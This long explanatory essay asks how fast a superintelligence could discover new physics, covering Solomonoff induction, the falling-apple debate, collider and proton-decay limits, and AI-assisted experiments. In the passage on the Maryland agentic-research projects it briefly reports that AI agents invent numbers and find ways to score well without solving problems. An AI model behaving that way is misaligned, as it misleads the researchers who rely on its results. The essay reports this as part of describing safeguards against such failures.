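Yudkowsky's 100 million candidates start out equal, but there are infinitely many possible laws, and a reasoner cannot give them all the same probability. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that favours simple hypotheses. He treated each hypothesis as a computer program that outputs data, and halved its weight for every extra bit of length. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the resulting probability of a string of data x as

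M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x. To find the probability that the next bit is 1, the reasoner divides M(x followed by 1) by M(x). A program that is 10 bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight, so it needs more than 10 bits of evidence in its favour to overtake.

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) derives a strong guarantee for this method, which holds for any weighted mixture of predictors. The proof measures a predictor's error in bits, based on how low a probability it gave each outcome. If one predictor in the mixture starts with weight w, the mixture's total error exceeds that predictor's by at most −log₂ w. For a program 500 bits long, the excess is at most 500 bits, however much data follows. But the guarantee covers only predictions, and a mixture could predict falling apples well with Newton's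 theory without ever needing Einstein's.

No computer can carry out the method exactly, because some programs run forever without producing any more output and no general procedure can identify them all. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved a related result, that no computable predictor can eventually learn every pattern a computer can generate. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. For any computable predictor, a program can run the predictor at each step and output the bit to which the predictor assigned the lower probability. The predictor never learns the pattern this program generates. A computer can approximate M more and more closely, but it cannot in general compute how close the approximation is.

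Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend Solomonoff's method as the right theoretical account of learning from experience, while Sterkenburg doubts that it gives a foundation for preferring simple theories. One problem is that the method measures simplicity by program length, which depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters every length by no more than a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters when there is a lot of data but can determine which theory is preferred when there is very little.

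Yudkowsky used the method only as an upper limit on what anyone could infer. He said he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence would never come close to using its data that efficiently.

### What three frames can measure

A typical webcam takes 30 frames a second. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the distances the apple has fallen in three successive frames, then

(y₃ − y₂) − (y₂ − y₁) = 9.8 m/s² × (1/30 s)² ≈ 1.1 cm

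The apple therefore falls about 1.1 centimetres further in the second interval than in the first. If the picture covers one metre of height with 1,080 pixels, the difference is about 12 pixels, which is easy to see. This rules out a constant speed, but it does not show that the acceleration is constant, because any three points fit some constant acceleration. The machine would also need the frame rate and the size of the apple to express the result in metres and seconds.

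At the Earth's surface, general relativity changes the Newtonian acceleration by a fraction of about

GM / (Rc²) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

where M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, G is Newton's constant and c is the speed of light. This is 7 parts in 10 billion. It changes the 1.1 centimetres by about 8 trillionths of a metre, which is less than a tenth of the width of a hydrogen atom and about eight billionths of a pixel. Even a perfect camera would not help. In Newton's theory a slightly heavier Earth would produce the same extra acceleration, and the video contains no separate measurement of the Earth's mass.

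The two theories therefore give the apple's motion practically the same probability. The fraction in the Bayesian rule is about 1, so the odds after the third frame are almost the same as before the first and depend only on the prior. If either general relativity or Newton's theory takes 10 more bits to specify than the other, it starts about 1,000 to 1 behind and stays there.

Yudkowsky's claim is then almost trivially true of Solomonoff's ideal reasoner, which gives some weight to every computable theory, including general relativity, before it sees the apple or any other data.

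### Two pictures by titotal

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal argued that Yudkowsky's passage was wrong or at least misleading. He took it to mean that three frames would make Newton's law of gravity highly probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly probable. This is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's. titotal accepted that other readings were possible, but he thought that inventing the equations would be worth little by itself, since a monkey with a typewriter could do that.

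He agreed that a superintelligence could learn a lot very quickly. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near the middle of its image move further than points near the edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame reveals acceleration. Each later frame adds less, and the twenty-first adds almost nothing new.

A video of apples also does not reveal that masses attract one another. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 trillionths of a newton. With no other forces acting, each would move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because he forgot to divide the force by the apple's mass, but this does not affect his argument.) He estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, billions of times more than the attraction between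 the apples. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

An apple falling at a constant acceleration has many possible explanations. The ground might pull on everything with the same force, or objects might speed up by themselves. To explain the fall with Newton's law, the machine would have to assume that there is an unseen body outside the picture, about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in it. It would also have no evidence that gravity weakens with distance, because gravity one metre higher up is weaker by only about 3 parts in 10 million, far too little for a webcam to detect. One reader answered that an inverse-square law is natural in three-dimensional space, and titotal agreed that it deserved consideration.

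Another of titotal's alternatives is that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. This is Einstein's closed box again, but Einstein already had good evidence that gravity exists. Without that evidence, the spaceship is just one more possible explanation.

titotal had illustrated his post with a picture of an apple and another of some grass, and had invited readers to work out how a superintelligence could get from them to general relativity. Near the end he revealed that both were computer graphics, and that the programs behind them included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. Any method that reads relativity off these pictures must either make a mistake or rely on something else. One reader suggested what else it might rely on. Somebody made the pictures, so the machine could ask what kind of universe produces beings who draw apples. But a picture of a teapot would serve equally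 well for that argument, so the apple's fall adds nothing to it.

### Is general relativity the simpler theory?

titotal's post, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, drew a long series of replies on LessWrong. One reader objected that he had treated Newton's theory as the default without giving a reason. The central equation of general relativity fits on one line:

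R_μν − ½R g_μν + Λg_μν = κT_μν

The left side, apart from the term with the constant Λ, describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes matter and energy. To a mind as familiar with curved spaces as people are with flat ones, the equation might look no more complicated than Newton's law. If the machine already knew quantum field theory, general relativity might look simpler still, because a massless particle with the spin expected of the graviton leads to Einstein's theory when gravity is weak.

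titotal answered that Newton's law needs fewer symbols and less computer code. The reader replied that this confused two kinds of simplicity, since a theory can be short to state but slow to compute. Physicists admire the theory of the strong force for its short equations, although they cannot solve them in general. Solomonoff's prior depends only on a program's length and ignores how long it takes to run. The program does have to include some method of solving the equations, however slow, so titotal's point about code is not entirely beside the point.

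The single line also leaves out many definitions. R_μν stands for a long expression in the rates of change of g_μν, and the line represents ten linked equations. A fair comparison would require writing both theories as complete programs in the same language, and which program is shorter might still depend on the language. A language with curved geometry built in would favor Einstein's theory, and the decision to build it in is a judgement about what the world is like.

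The two moved closer to agreement. titotal accepted that general relativity might count as the simpler theory for someone who knew everything Einstein knew, including the laws of electromagnetism. The reader declined to defend the claim about three frames.

Constant downward acceleration is a simpler account of the falling apple than Newton's or Einstein's theory. titotal remarked that he would just use this rule if he were simulating an apple falling in a room. It is shorter than both theories and fits the three frames as well as they do.

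### What else is in a photograph

A real picture contains more than the position of an apple. Three uncompressed frames of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, hold about 150 million bits. According to one reply, Yudkowsky has put the complexity of the laws of physics at about 500 bits. Other readers suggested that the colours, shadows and blurred edges could reveal how light behaves. A machine might get from a good theory of light to special relativity, and then to gravity. One reader argued that apples and grass could not exist in a purely Newtonian world, because they depend on chemistry, which depends on quantum mechanics.

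The count of 150 million bits is misleading, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar and much of the remaining variation is camera noise. Yudkowsky himself had said that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version. titotal's example of a large image with little useful information was a 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on.

A webcam's colours give limited information about the spectrum of light. To discover the quantum theory of light, as Planck began to do in 1900, the machine would need measurements of the light's brightness at many wavelengths. A webcam records only three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, and the machine has no information about which wavelengths the camera's filters let through. Many different mixtures of light produce the same three numbers. The reader who had suggested using the apple's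 spectrum agreed that the task would be substantially harder without a spectrograph, an instrument that separates light by wavelength.

The argument from chemistry is sound in principle, but using it would take enormous computing power. The machine would have to work out which possible laws allow apples to grow, and physicists struggle to simulate even much smaller quantum systems exactly. Solomonoff's ideal reasoner could do this because it has unlimited computing power, but a physical machine would have to find shortcuts, and nobody knows how good those could be.

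Even an ideal reasoner cannot predict pixels from the laws of physics alone. Its hypothesis must also specify that there is a planet with apples on it, that a camera is pointing at one of them, and how the camera turns light into numbers. One of the replies called these additions bridge rules and argued that they take far more bits than the laws. Singling out one cubic metre and one second in the history of the observable universe takes about 330 bits, which is most of Yudkowsky's 500. Specifying the apple, the camera and the file format would take additional bits.

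Solomonoff's prior counts all these bits equally, so the reasoner might prefer a hypothesis with more complicated laws and simpler bridge rules. For example, the basic laws might describe coloured shapes moving across a grid, with no planet or camera. Another reader thought that the bridge rules could fit into about a megabyte and that a gigabyte of video might be enough to find the laws. These are guesses, and nobody can calculate the answer exactly. But a reasoner that chose the shortest explanation of three frames could easily end up with a theory that describes the pictures and not the physical world that produced them.

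### Listing, favouring and knowing

Yudkowsky's sentence is defensible if it means only that a superintelligence would include general relativity among its hypotheses. Mathematicians worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the 19th century, before it had any use in physics, and a machine with enough time could do the same and consider whether physical space is curved. But the apple would contribute very little to this. The machine would favour general relativity only if its prior already did, and to know that the theory is true it would need observations that rival theories fail to predict.

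A long list is still valuable, because a scientist can use it to choose what to measure next. A machine that had both theories of gravity could work out that they predict different orbits for Mercury and different paths for starlight passing near the Sun, and request those two observations first. It might then need far fewer observations than physicists did. This is compatible with titotal's conclusion that a machine could find the laws of physics much faster than people did, but only with observations "fit for purpose".

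A real system would start with far more than three frames. Developers train language models on much of the scientific literature, which already includes general relativity, a century of tests of it, and the other laws that guided Einstein. The 1911 test is closer to this situation than the webcam example is. The question is whether published measurements contain enough evidence for the next theory. If two candidates agree on everything measured so far, as theories that differ only at very high energies do, greater intelligence cannot determine from the data which is right. But if the decisive evidence has already been published, a machine that can read and remember the whole literature might notice it years before anyone else.

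The history of the hydrogen atom shows how much time such a machine could save. In 1885 Johann Balmer published a formula for the wavelengths of visible light hydrogen gives off, which went unexplained until Niels Bohr derived it from a model of the atom in 1913. A faster reasoner might have saved some of those 28 years, but it would have struggled to save them all. Bohr's model has electrons circling a tiny nucleus, which Ernest Rutherford first inferred in 1911 from experiments in which his colleagues fired particles at gold foil.

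## When must discovery wait for experiments?

Rutherford's team fired particles at gold foil using equipment that fitted on a table. Physicists looking for a new fundamental theory today may need far larger machines, because at the energies they can now reach, such a theory probably predicts almost the same results as the accepted ones.

### Why high energies leave faint traces

Astronomers can calculate a planet's orbit without knowing its geography. Similarly, Skiba (2010) points out in *TASI Lectures on Effective Field Theory and Precision Electroweak Measurements* that physicists can calculate the light hydrogen gives off without knowing that the proton contains quarks. Effective theories rely on such details being unnecessary, and in particle physics they leave out any particle too heavy to produce at the energies of interest.

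A short calculation shows how little the heavy particles matter. Particles exert forces on one another by exchanging other particles. If the exchanged particle has mass M (measured as an energy) and the exchange involves energy E, it contributes to the amplitude an amount proportional to

g² / (M² − E²)

where g is the strength of the force. When E is much smaller than M, this is almost exactly g²/M². A massless particle such as the photon contributes about g²/E². If the two forces are equally strong, the heavy particle's share relative to the photon's is therefore

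(g²/M²) / (g²/E²) = (E/M)²

The share is never quite zero because, according to *Introduction to Effective Field Theory*, quantum mechanics allows a heavy particle to appear very briefly even when there is too little energy to produce it.

In 1948 Julian Schwinger calculated the electron's magnetism using only electrons and photons. His answer agreed with experiment to within a few percent, even though he left out the weak force, which nobody yet understood. Physicists now know the value of the electron's magnetism to more than ten digits, and Skiba notes that their calculations match it without any input from physics at much higher energies. He gives this as the reason for building powerful accelerators. If low-energy experiments were sensitive to everything, improving their precision would make more sense.

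Physicists expect quantum gravity to become important near the Planck scale, at about 10¹⁹ billion electronvolts (GeV). For a collider that reaches 10,000 GeV, roughly the energy of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the effect would be about

(10⁴ / 10¹⁹)² = 10⁻³⁰

Counting n collisions measures a rate to about one part in √n, so detecting a change this small would take about 10⁶⁰ collisions. The LHC produces about a billion a second, so it would need more than 10³³ times the age of the universe. A ring with the LHC's magnets that reached the Planck scale directly would be about 2,000 light-years around. A physicist writing for Science 2.0 in November 2026 wouldn't call a theory testable if its only test needs an accelerator as big around as the Earth's orbit. The Planck-scale ring would be about 20 million times larger than that.

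Some cosmic rays have higher energies than the LHC can reach, but still not high enough. The most energetic carry about 10¹¹ GeV, according to *EPFL Lectures on General Relativity as a Quantum Field Theory* (2017). Most of that energy is unavailable when a cosmic ray hits a particle at rest in the atmosphere, so the collision is equivalent to one at about 400,000 GeV in a collider.

These figures assume that new effects begin at the Planck scale. Some versions of string theory put them near 10¹¹ GeV, and theories with large extra dimensions could put them within the LHC's range, as *The Case for Space-Based Particle Colliders* (2026) notes. The LHC has found no sign of extra dimensions so far. The quantum gravity proposal of November 2026 might differ from general relativity only near the Planck scale, in which case no foreseeable collider could test it.

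### Watching protons

Experimenters can sometimes get around the shortage of energy by looking for a process that the known forces forbid. A tiny correction to a common process is easy to miss, but even one clear example of a forbidden process would be a discovery.

Physicists learned about the weak force from muons decades before an accelerator first produced a W boson in 1983. A muon is a heavier relative of the electron, and it can turn into an electron through the weak force but not through electromagnetism. The weak force causes this change through the W boson, even though that particle has about 760 times the muon's mass.

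Proton decay would reveal much higher energies. Grand unified theories merge the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces into one at around 10¹⁶ GeV, and most of them allow a proton to decay, for example into a positron and a particle called a pion. The amplitude for this is proportional to 1/M², where M is the mass of the particle responsible. The probability is the square of the amplitude, so the proton's average lifetime grows as M⁴. *Probing the Supersymmetric Grand Unified Theories with Anomaly Mediation* (2026) uses the estimate

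lifetime ≈ 10³⁵ years × (M / 10¹⁶ GeV)⁴

Experimenters can test for proton lifetimes far longer than the universe's age of about 10¹⁰ years by watching many protons at once. The Super-Kamiokande detector is a tank of 50,000 tons of very pure water under a Japanese mountain, lined with more than 11,000 light sensors to detect the flash from a decay. In *Search for proton decay via p→e+π0 and p→μ+π0*, Takenaka, Abe and colleagues (2020) analysed data equivalent to watching 450,000 tons of water, which contain about 1.5 × 10³⁵ protons, for a year. With an average lifetime of 2.4 × 10³⁴ years, about six of those protons would have decayed into a positron and a pion. Allowing for decays the detector would miss, the team should have seen two or three. They saw none and concluded that the lifetime for this decay is probably longer.

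Putting 2.4 × 10³⁴ years into the formula gives M ≈ 7 × 10¹⁵ GeV, which is 700 billion times the energy of the collider in the earlier example. The exact figure depends on the theory, because the formula uses typical values for several other quantities.

Negative results like this one have already ruled out theories. The simplest grand unified theory, from 1974, predicted a proton lifetime near 10³⁰ years, which detectors in the United States and Japan ruled out in the 1980s, according to *Ad Astra White Paper* (2026). Further progress is slow because the lifetime grows as the fourth power of the unification energy, so a detector that can measure lifetimes five times as long reaches energies only 1.5 times as high. Observing proton decay would also reveal little more than the approximate mass of the particles that cause it. *The Case for Space-Based Particle Colliders* argues that only a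 collider near the unification energy could show what particles exist there.

A superintelligence might help fundamental physics most by devising more tests like this one. Finding a forbidden process that an experiment could detect takes knowledge and ingenuity, and the resulting test can replace an accelerator that nobody could build. Such a test may not exist for every theory.

### From prediction to detection

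Even a feasible test can take decades. Three famous predictions give an idea of where the time goes:

| Prediction | Thinking | Engineering | Building and running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrino (1930–1956) | 4 years, to Fermi's theory | 18 years, to the choice of a reactor as the source | 4 years |
| Higgs boson (1964–2012) | 12 years, to the first detailed guide to looking for it | 18 years, to the approval of the LHC | 18 years |
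| Gravitational waves (1916–2015) | 41 years, to an account of how to detect them | 33 years, to the approval of the LIGO detectors | 25 years |

These divisions are rough, since thinking continued throughout and the engineering years include long waits for money.

Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino to explain energy that seemed to disappear in radioactive decay. In 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls used Enrico Fermi's new theory to estimate how rarely neutrinos would interact with matter, and concluded that there was no practical way to observe one. Their conclusion was reasonable because nuclear reactors produce neutrinos in enormous numbers, and the first one did not start until 1942. Fred Reines and Clyde Cowan at Los Alamos first planned to put a detector beside an atomic bomb test. CERN Courier reports that the laboratory's director approved the plan, and that others urged Reines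 and Cowan in late 1952 to use a reactor instead. The pair also had to scale up the use of a liquid that flashes when charged particles cross it, because researchers had only used about a litre at a time. They built a small prototype in 1953, according to Alcazar, an archivist at Los Alamos, and detected neutrinos three years later.

A better thinker might have suggested the reactor sooner, but could not have replaced the wartime industry that built reactors.

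Theory did not predict the Higgs boson's mass, so physicists had to search one energy range after another with successively larger machines. The United States began building a collider more powerful than the LHC, but Congress cancelled it in 1993. The LHC started up in September 2008, and nine days later a faulty electrical connection between two magnets caused damage that took more than a year to repair. AI might have caught the faulty connection, but it would have had a harder time preventing the cancellation.

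Gravitational waves are the best case for AI, because confusion caused much of the wait. For decades physicists, including Einstein at one point, doubted that the waves were real. According to Northwestern University (2016), Felix Pirani, a young postdoctoral researcher, gave the first explanation of how one might detect them in a talk in 1957. A superintelligence with Einstein's equations could probably have resolved this confusion in 1916.

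The rest would have been harder to shorten. Joseph Weber built the first detectors, large metal bars, in the 1960s, and Rainer Weiss published the first serious analysis of a laser-based detector in 1972. LIGO's two sites were complete in 1999 but took seven more years to reach their intended sensitivity (The Tech, 2025). Those instruments detected nothing, and LIGO succeeded only after an upgrade that began in 2010. Thorne and Weiss, two of its founders, wrote that the leap from prototypes to the advanced detectors was too great for one step. The builders had to run the early version to learn what went wrong with it.

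The three waits total 173 years, 57 of them spent on thinking. If AI had eliminated the thinking time and halved the engineering time, about 82 years would have remained, a speed-up of roughly two. However, three successful predictions are a small and favourable sample.

### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a general version of this point in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and asked what would still limit it. He borrowed the idea of marginal returns from economics. Just as an air force short of planes gains little from more pilots, a science short of data may gain little from more intelligence.

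Amodei's example is particle physics, where physicists have invented many theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them. He doubted that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by building a bigger accelerator sooner. Amodei sells AI, so he has no obvious motive to understate what it can do.

He was much more optimistic about biology, where he thought more talented researchers could make the major discoveries at least ten times as fast. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He also expected intelligence to find ways around many of the limits over time, such as by inventing cheaper experiments. His argument is therefore mainly about delay, and he did not estimate how long physics would be delayed.

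One reply is that physicists already have data they cannot explain. In 1998 Super-Kamiokande showed that neutrinos change type as they travel and therefore have mass, but the original Standard Model assumed they had none (Sözcü, *Dağın altında 50 milyon litre saf su içeren dev bir rezerv saklıyorlar*). Astronomers have even more evidence for dark matter. A superintelligence might build on these facts as Einstein built on his few clues.

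However, these clues fit too many theories. Physicists can add neutrino masses to the Standard Model with or without making the neutrino its own antiparticle, and measurements of neutrinos changing type come out the same either way. Dark matter candidates span more than 80 powers of ten in mass. A superintelligence might find one candidate far more elegant than the others, but physicists would still want to detect it.

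### Searching the archives

Another reply is that physicists have not fully analysed the data they have. In 2007 Duncan Lorimer and colleagues reported an intense burst of radio waves from far outside our galaxy. A telescope in Australia had recorded it in 2001, but nobody had noticed it. Astronomers have since found thousands of these fast radio bursts. An AI that searched every archive could plausibly find other overlooked phenomena.

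Particle physics has large archives too, but comparing results from different papers is slow manual work. Cakir and Yerlikaya (2026), in *From Experimental Limits to Physical Insight*, built AI agents to do this. In case studies with recent searches from CMS, one of the two largest LHC experiments, the agents found the relevant measurements, redrew the limits on hypothetical particles from the published numbers, and compared them across papers. This saves physicists time, but the agents worked with published limits and did not look for new particles in the collision data.

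In a conventional search, physicists choose a hypothetical particle, simulate the debris it would leave, and look for a match, so they can miss a particle that nobody has imagined. In an anomaly search, they don't choose a particle in advance. One method is to sort collisions by the total mass of the debris, because a new particle would produce extra collisions near its own mass. Physicists then train a neural network to distinguish the collisions in one narrow range of masses from those in the neighbouring ranges. Known processes look nearly the same in all these ranges, so if the network finds a difference, a new particle may be the cause. The physicists keep the collisions that the network rates as most unusual and check whether they cluster around one mass.

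ATLAS, the other large LHC experiment, published a search of this kind in 2020. It covered pairs of particle jets with total masses from 1,800 to 8,200 GeV and found no significant excess. Anomaly searches have become more common since, but none has led to an accepted new particle. The method also works poorly for very rare particles, because the network has too few examples to learn from.

The LHC's detectors can store only a tiny fraction of the collisions, and automatic filters discard the rest almost immediately. If the filters threw away the evidence for a new particle, even a superintelligence would need another run to discover it.

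### AI in the laboratory

AI can also help to design the next instrument. LIGO detects gravitational waves by sending laser light down two four-kilometre arms and comparing the light when it returns, because a passing wave slightly changes the arms' lengths. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari report that even ten optical elements can be arranged in more than 100 million other ways (*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, 2023; published in *Physical Review X*, 2025).

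A program cannot easily improve a layout by small steps if each step means adding or removing a mirror. Krenn and colleagues solved this by starting with a grid full of mirrors and beam splitters, each with adjustable properties. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so the program could reach very different layouts by gradually changing these properties. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 of these adjustable properties. The program ran many searches in parallel, kept the best designs, and removed parts that made no difference.

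It found about 50 designs that, in simulation, outperform Voyager, a proposed successor to the current LIGO detectors. For a fair comparison, the physicists first had a computer optimise Voyager's settings for each task. The best design for supernovae was on average 1.6 times as sensitive as Voyager and could detect nearly four times as many. The gain in detections is larger because the number of sources within range grows roughly as the cube of the distance. For the aftermath of collisions between neutron stars, sensitivity improved by a factor of 4.1 and the possible detection rate by a factor of almost 70. Many of the designs pump laser light into the arms from the sides, which people had not normally done. One design needs two 36-watt lasers instead of Voyager's single 152-watt laser.

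The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time, or roughly two months on 1,000 processors. That is short compared with LIGO's history, but nobody has built any of the designs. Krenn and colleagues say most would not require drastic changes to the existing sites. The program was a numerical optimiser, not a language model, so people chose what the detectors should look for, such as supernovae. People also worked out why the designs performed well.

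By 2026 language-model agents were working with real equipment, as in the laser experiment at Yale. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes six projects at the University of Maryland. In one, an agent set up an uncalibrated spectrometer, which picks up signals from atomic nuclei with a diamond sensor, and used it to measure their frequency to about one hertz. In another, an agent used blurred magnetic images to work out which way each of 2,178 tiny magnetic islands pointed. Reed and colleagues believe nobody had done this before for such an array with images of that resolution. Agents also found a model of light-emitting defects in a crystal that fits the data better than published models, and a sequence of control pulses that performs more than ten times better in simulation.

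All of these are useful, but people directed the work and took responsibility for the results. Reed and colleagues explain why they did not leave the agents to work alone. A computer can check a formal proof, but a model of a real apparatus is always approximate, and the data contain noise and biases the agent may not know about. Agents also invent numbers, settle on an answer too early, and find ways to score well without solving the problem. To limit these failures, the physicists fixed the scoring rule in advance and had separate agents check the work. They have not yet measured how much these precautions help.

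### Small experiments and large machines

How much AI can speed up discovery therefore depends heavily on the field. In condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, a test can take only months, and many laboratories can repeat it. In 2006 Andrei Bernevig, Taylor Hughes and Shoucheng Zhang predicted that thin layers of mercury telluride would conduct electricity along their edges but not through the middle. Laurens Molenkamp's group in Würzburg, which already knew how to make the material, observed the effect in 2007. If an AI proposed 1,000 materials with unusual properties, experimenters could make many of them and give it the results.

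This is where AI seems most likely to find new laws in data, as the Emory group did with dusty plasma. Such discoveries would rarely change fundamental theories, because physicists already know the basic laws governing electrons and nuclei in ordinary materials.

A few small experiments do test the fundamental theories. In 2023 a group in Boulder, Colorado, used trapped molecules to check whether the electron's charge is slightly lopsided. The Standard Model predicts an effect far too small to measure, so detecting any lopsidedness would be a sign of new particles. The group found none, and its result constrains many kinds of hypothetical particles with masses above 10,000 GeV. AI could help design and run more experiments like this without waiting for a new collider.

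Physicists don't yet have small experiments for other questions. The Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment in South Dakota will study whether neutrinos and antineutrinos behave differently, which might help explain why the universe contains far more matter than antimatter. Workers have lowered 2,600 steel beams underground one at a time, and the first neutrino beam is due in 2031, according to UNIAN's *A giant laboratory is being built near South Dakota*. Hyper-Kamiokande, the successor to Super-Kamiokande, will hold 260,000 tons of water. Rising material costs forced a redesign and delayed its start from 2027 to 2028, The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Hyper-Kamiokande Underground Neutrino Observatory in Japan Unveils 94-Meter Cavern* (2025) reported. The detector should need ten years of data to become sensitive to proton lifetimes of 10³⁵ years, according to *Understanding the impact of nuclear effects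 on proton decay searches* (2026). If an AI wrote down the correct grand unified theory today and it predicted a lifetime that long, physicists would probably not know before the late 2030s whether protons decay as predicted.

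## Does new physics need a kind of intelligence that humans lack?

Physicists can keep looking for better theories while they wait for detectors such as Hyper-Kamiokande. Whether an AI could do better at this depends on why people have not already found such theories.

Some physics might be beyond any human mind, as prime numbers are beyond a dog. Other physics might be understandable but take longer than a lifetime to work out. William Shanks spent years calculating pi by hand and published 707 digits in 1873, the last 180 of them wrong. The millionth digit is no harder to understand than the ones he calculated, but nobody could reach it by hand.

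People may also have missed physics that they could have found. In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen asked whether quantum particles have hidden properties that fix the results of measurements in advance. In 1964 John Bell proved that no such properties can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics unless some influence travels faster than light. His proof is a few pages long and uses quantum theory that physicists already had in 1935.

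Nick Bostrom's book distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is best at tasks that divide into parts.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster at the work they can do.

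Quality superintelligence is strictly necessary only for physics beyond any human mind. If a theory would take a person 500 years, a fast enough AI could find it, and a collective might too if the work can be divided. A result like Bell's may require only someone of human intelligence who takes the question seriously. Bostrom adds that each kind of superintelligence could eventually build the others. A fast collective that could not understand quantum gravity might therefore still design a machine that could.

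### A thousand fast physicists

People found all known physics with ordinary human brains. This doesn't show that human-level thought, running faster and in many copies, would find more, because any physics that people are unable to find would still be unknown. However, minds adapted to finding food and avoiding predators did get as far as quantum mechanics, far beyond what their survival required.

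AI already does some of this work very quickly. According to Understanding AI, a Turkish physicist wrote in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 had recreated the core of his PhD thesis in 10 hours. The original had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculations. If he worked 2,000 hours that year, Claude was about 200 times as fast. But Claude was repeating work that someone had already shown to be possible, and the thesis may have been in its training data.

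Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 copies of an AI that thinks as well as a good physicist and 50 times as fast. Together they do 50,000 years of human thinking every year. They would not necessarily make 50,000 times as many discoveries as one physicist, because some steps have to be done in order and measurements take time. Imagine a problem that needs 200 years of one person's thinking, of which 150 are calculations that can run in parallel and 50 are steps that each depend on the one before. The problem also needs a measurement that takes five years.

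| Part of the work | One physicist | 1,000 copies at 50 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking that can be divided | 150 years | 26 hours |
| Thinking that must happen in order | 50 years | 1 year |
| Waiting for the measurement | 5 years | 5 years |
| Total | 205 years | about 6 years |

The copies finish about 34 times as fast as one physicist. A thousand human physicists would need about 55 years, so the copies are only nine times as fast as a human group of the same size. Doubling the number of copies would save 13 hours.

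The laboratory would do better to give each copy its own problem. Each copy would spend four years thinking and five waiting for experiments, so the laboratory would have 1,000 discoveries after nine years, about 23,000 times one physicist's rate. That would require 1,000 problems worth solving and 1,000 experiments running at once. The physics of materials probably has enough such problems, but fundamental theory has only a handful of big questions, and its experiments are the slowest and most expensive.

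Copies of one model are also likely to repeat one another's work. If each attempt at a problem has a 1 percent chance of success, at least one of 1,000 independent attempts will almost certainly succeed, but 1,000 copies that all make the same attempt still have only a 1 percent chance. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, except perhaps draw on the different knowledge and approaches that people bring to a group. Developers could try to imitate this variety by giving copies different instructions or training, but nobody knows how different their ideas would be.

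The copies would also have to keep up with each other's results. Human physicists already have this problem. From January to October 2026 they submitted about 30 percent more papers to the main online repository for high-energy theory than in the same months of 2025, according to Understanding AI. The biggest annual increase in the previous two decades was 8 percent. AI copies would read faster than people, but they would also write faster. If 1,000 copies each wrote one paper and read everyone else's, they would have to do almost a million readings.

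### Are humans universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", given enough speed and memory. He starts from the fact that some small sets of simple operations are universal, meaning that a machine that can perform them can imitate any other computer. One of these sets contains a single operation, which takes two bits and gives 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Engineers can build the logic of any digital computer out of it.

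Deutsch holds that all thinking is computation and that the brain is a universal computer. If so, a brain could in principle run any program that a machine can. A machine might be faster or have more memory, but he expects people to add the same technology to their own brains.

The astronomer Martin Rees thinks extraterrestrials might understand something as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes, because their brains have suitable hardware and ours do not. Deutsch replied, in the podcast interview *David Deutsch* by Dwarkesh Patel, that any special part of a brain works by sending signals and releasing chemicals, so an artificial device could calculate which signals to send and do the same job. A person who lacked that part could have the device fitted.

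But Deutsch's argument also applies to apes. He told Patel he would guess that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human intellect, though he thought it would be highly immoral to try. If an ape's brain is already good enough hardware to do quantum mechanics, then we can predict very little about what a creature will discover from the fact that its hardware is universal. The difference between apes and physicists would lie in their programs, and a machine might have a better program than ours.

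Deutsch denies that a better kind of program exists. Drawing on the philosopher Karl Popper, he argues that anything that can guess explanations and criticise them can in principle explain whatever can be explained. He may be right, but this is a philosophical theory about how knowledge grows and doesn't follow from the mathematics of computers.

Universality also puts no limit on how long a computation takes. A language model might do 100 billion multiplications to produce one word fragment. A person doing one multiplication a minute with a pencil, without sleep, would need 190,000 years to do the same, and might not understand the result. Deutsch accepts the point about time, and he gave Patel the example of finding the shortest route through many cities, which can take longer than the age of the universe. But he argues that technology will remove any difference in speed between people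 and machines. Patel doubted that the speed and memory of human brains could be expanded so easily, and nobody has done it yet.

The forum discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* includes a related objection. A truly universal computer has unlimited memory and can run any program, but a person has a finite brain that nobody can wipe and reload. If understanding a theory requires holding more ideas in mind at once than any person can, a difference in memory becomes a difference in kind of intelligence. Notebooks, computers and colleagues help, but they may not be enough if a discovery depends on one mind seeing all the pieces together.

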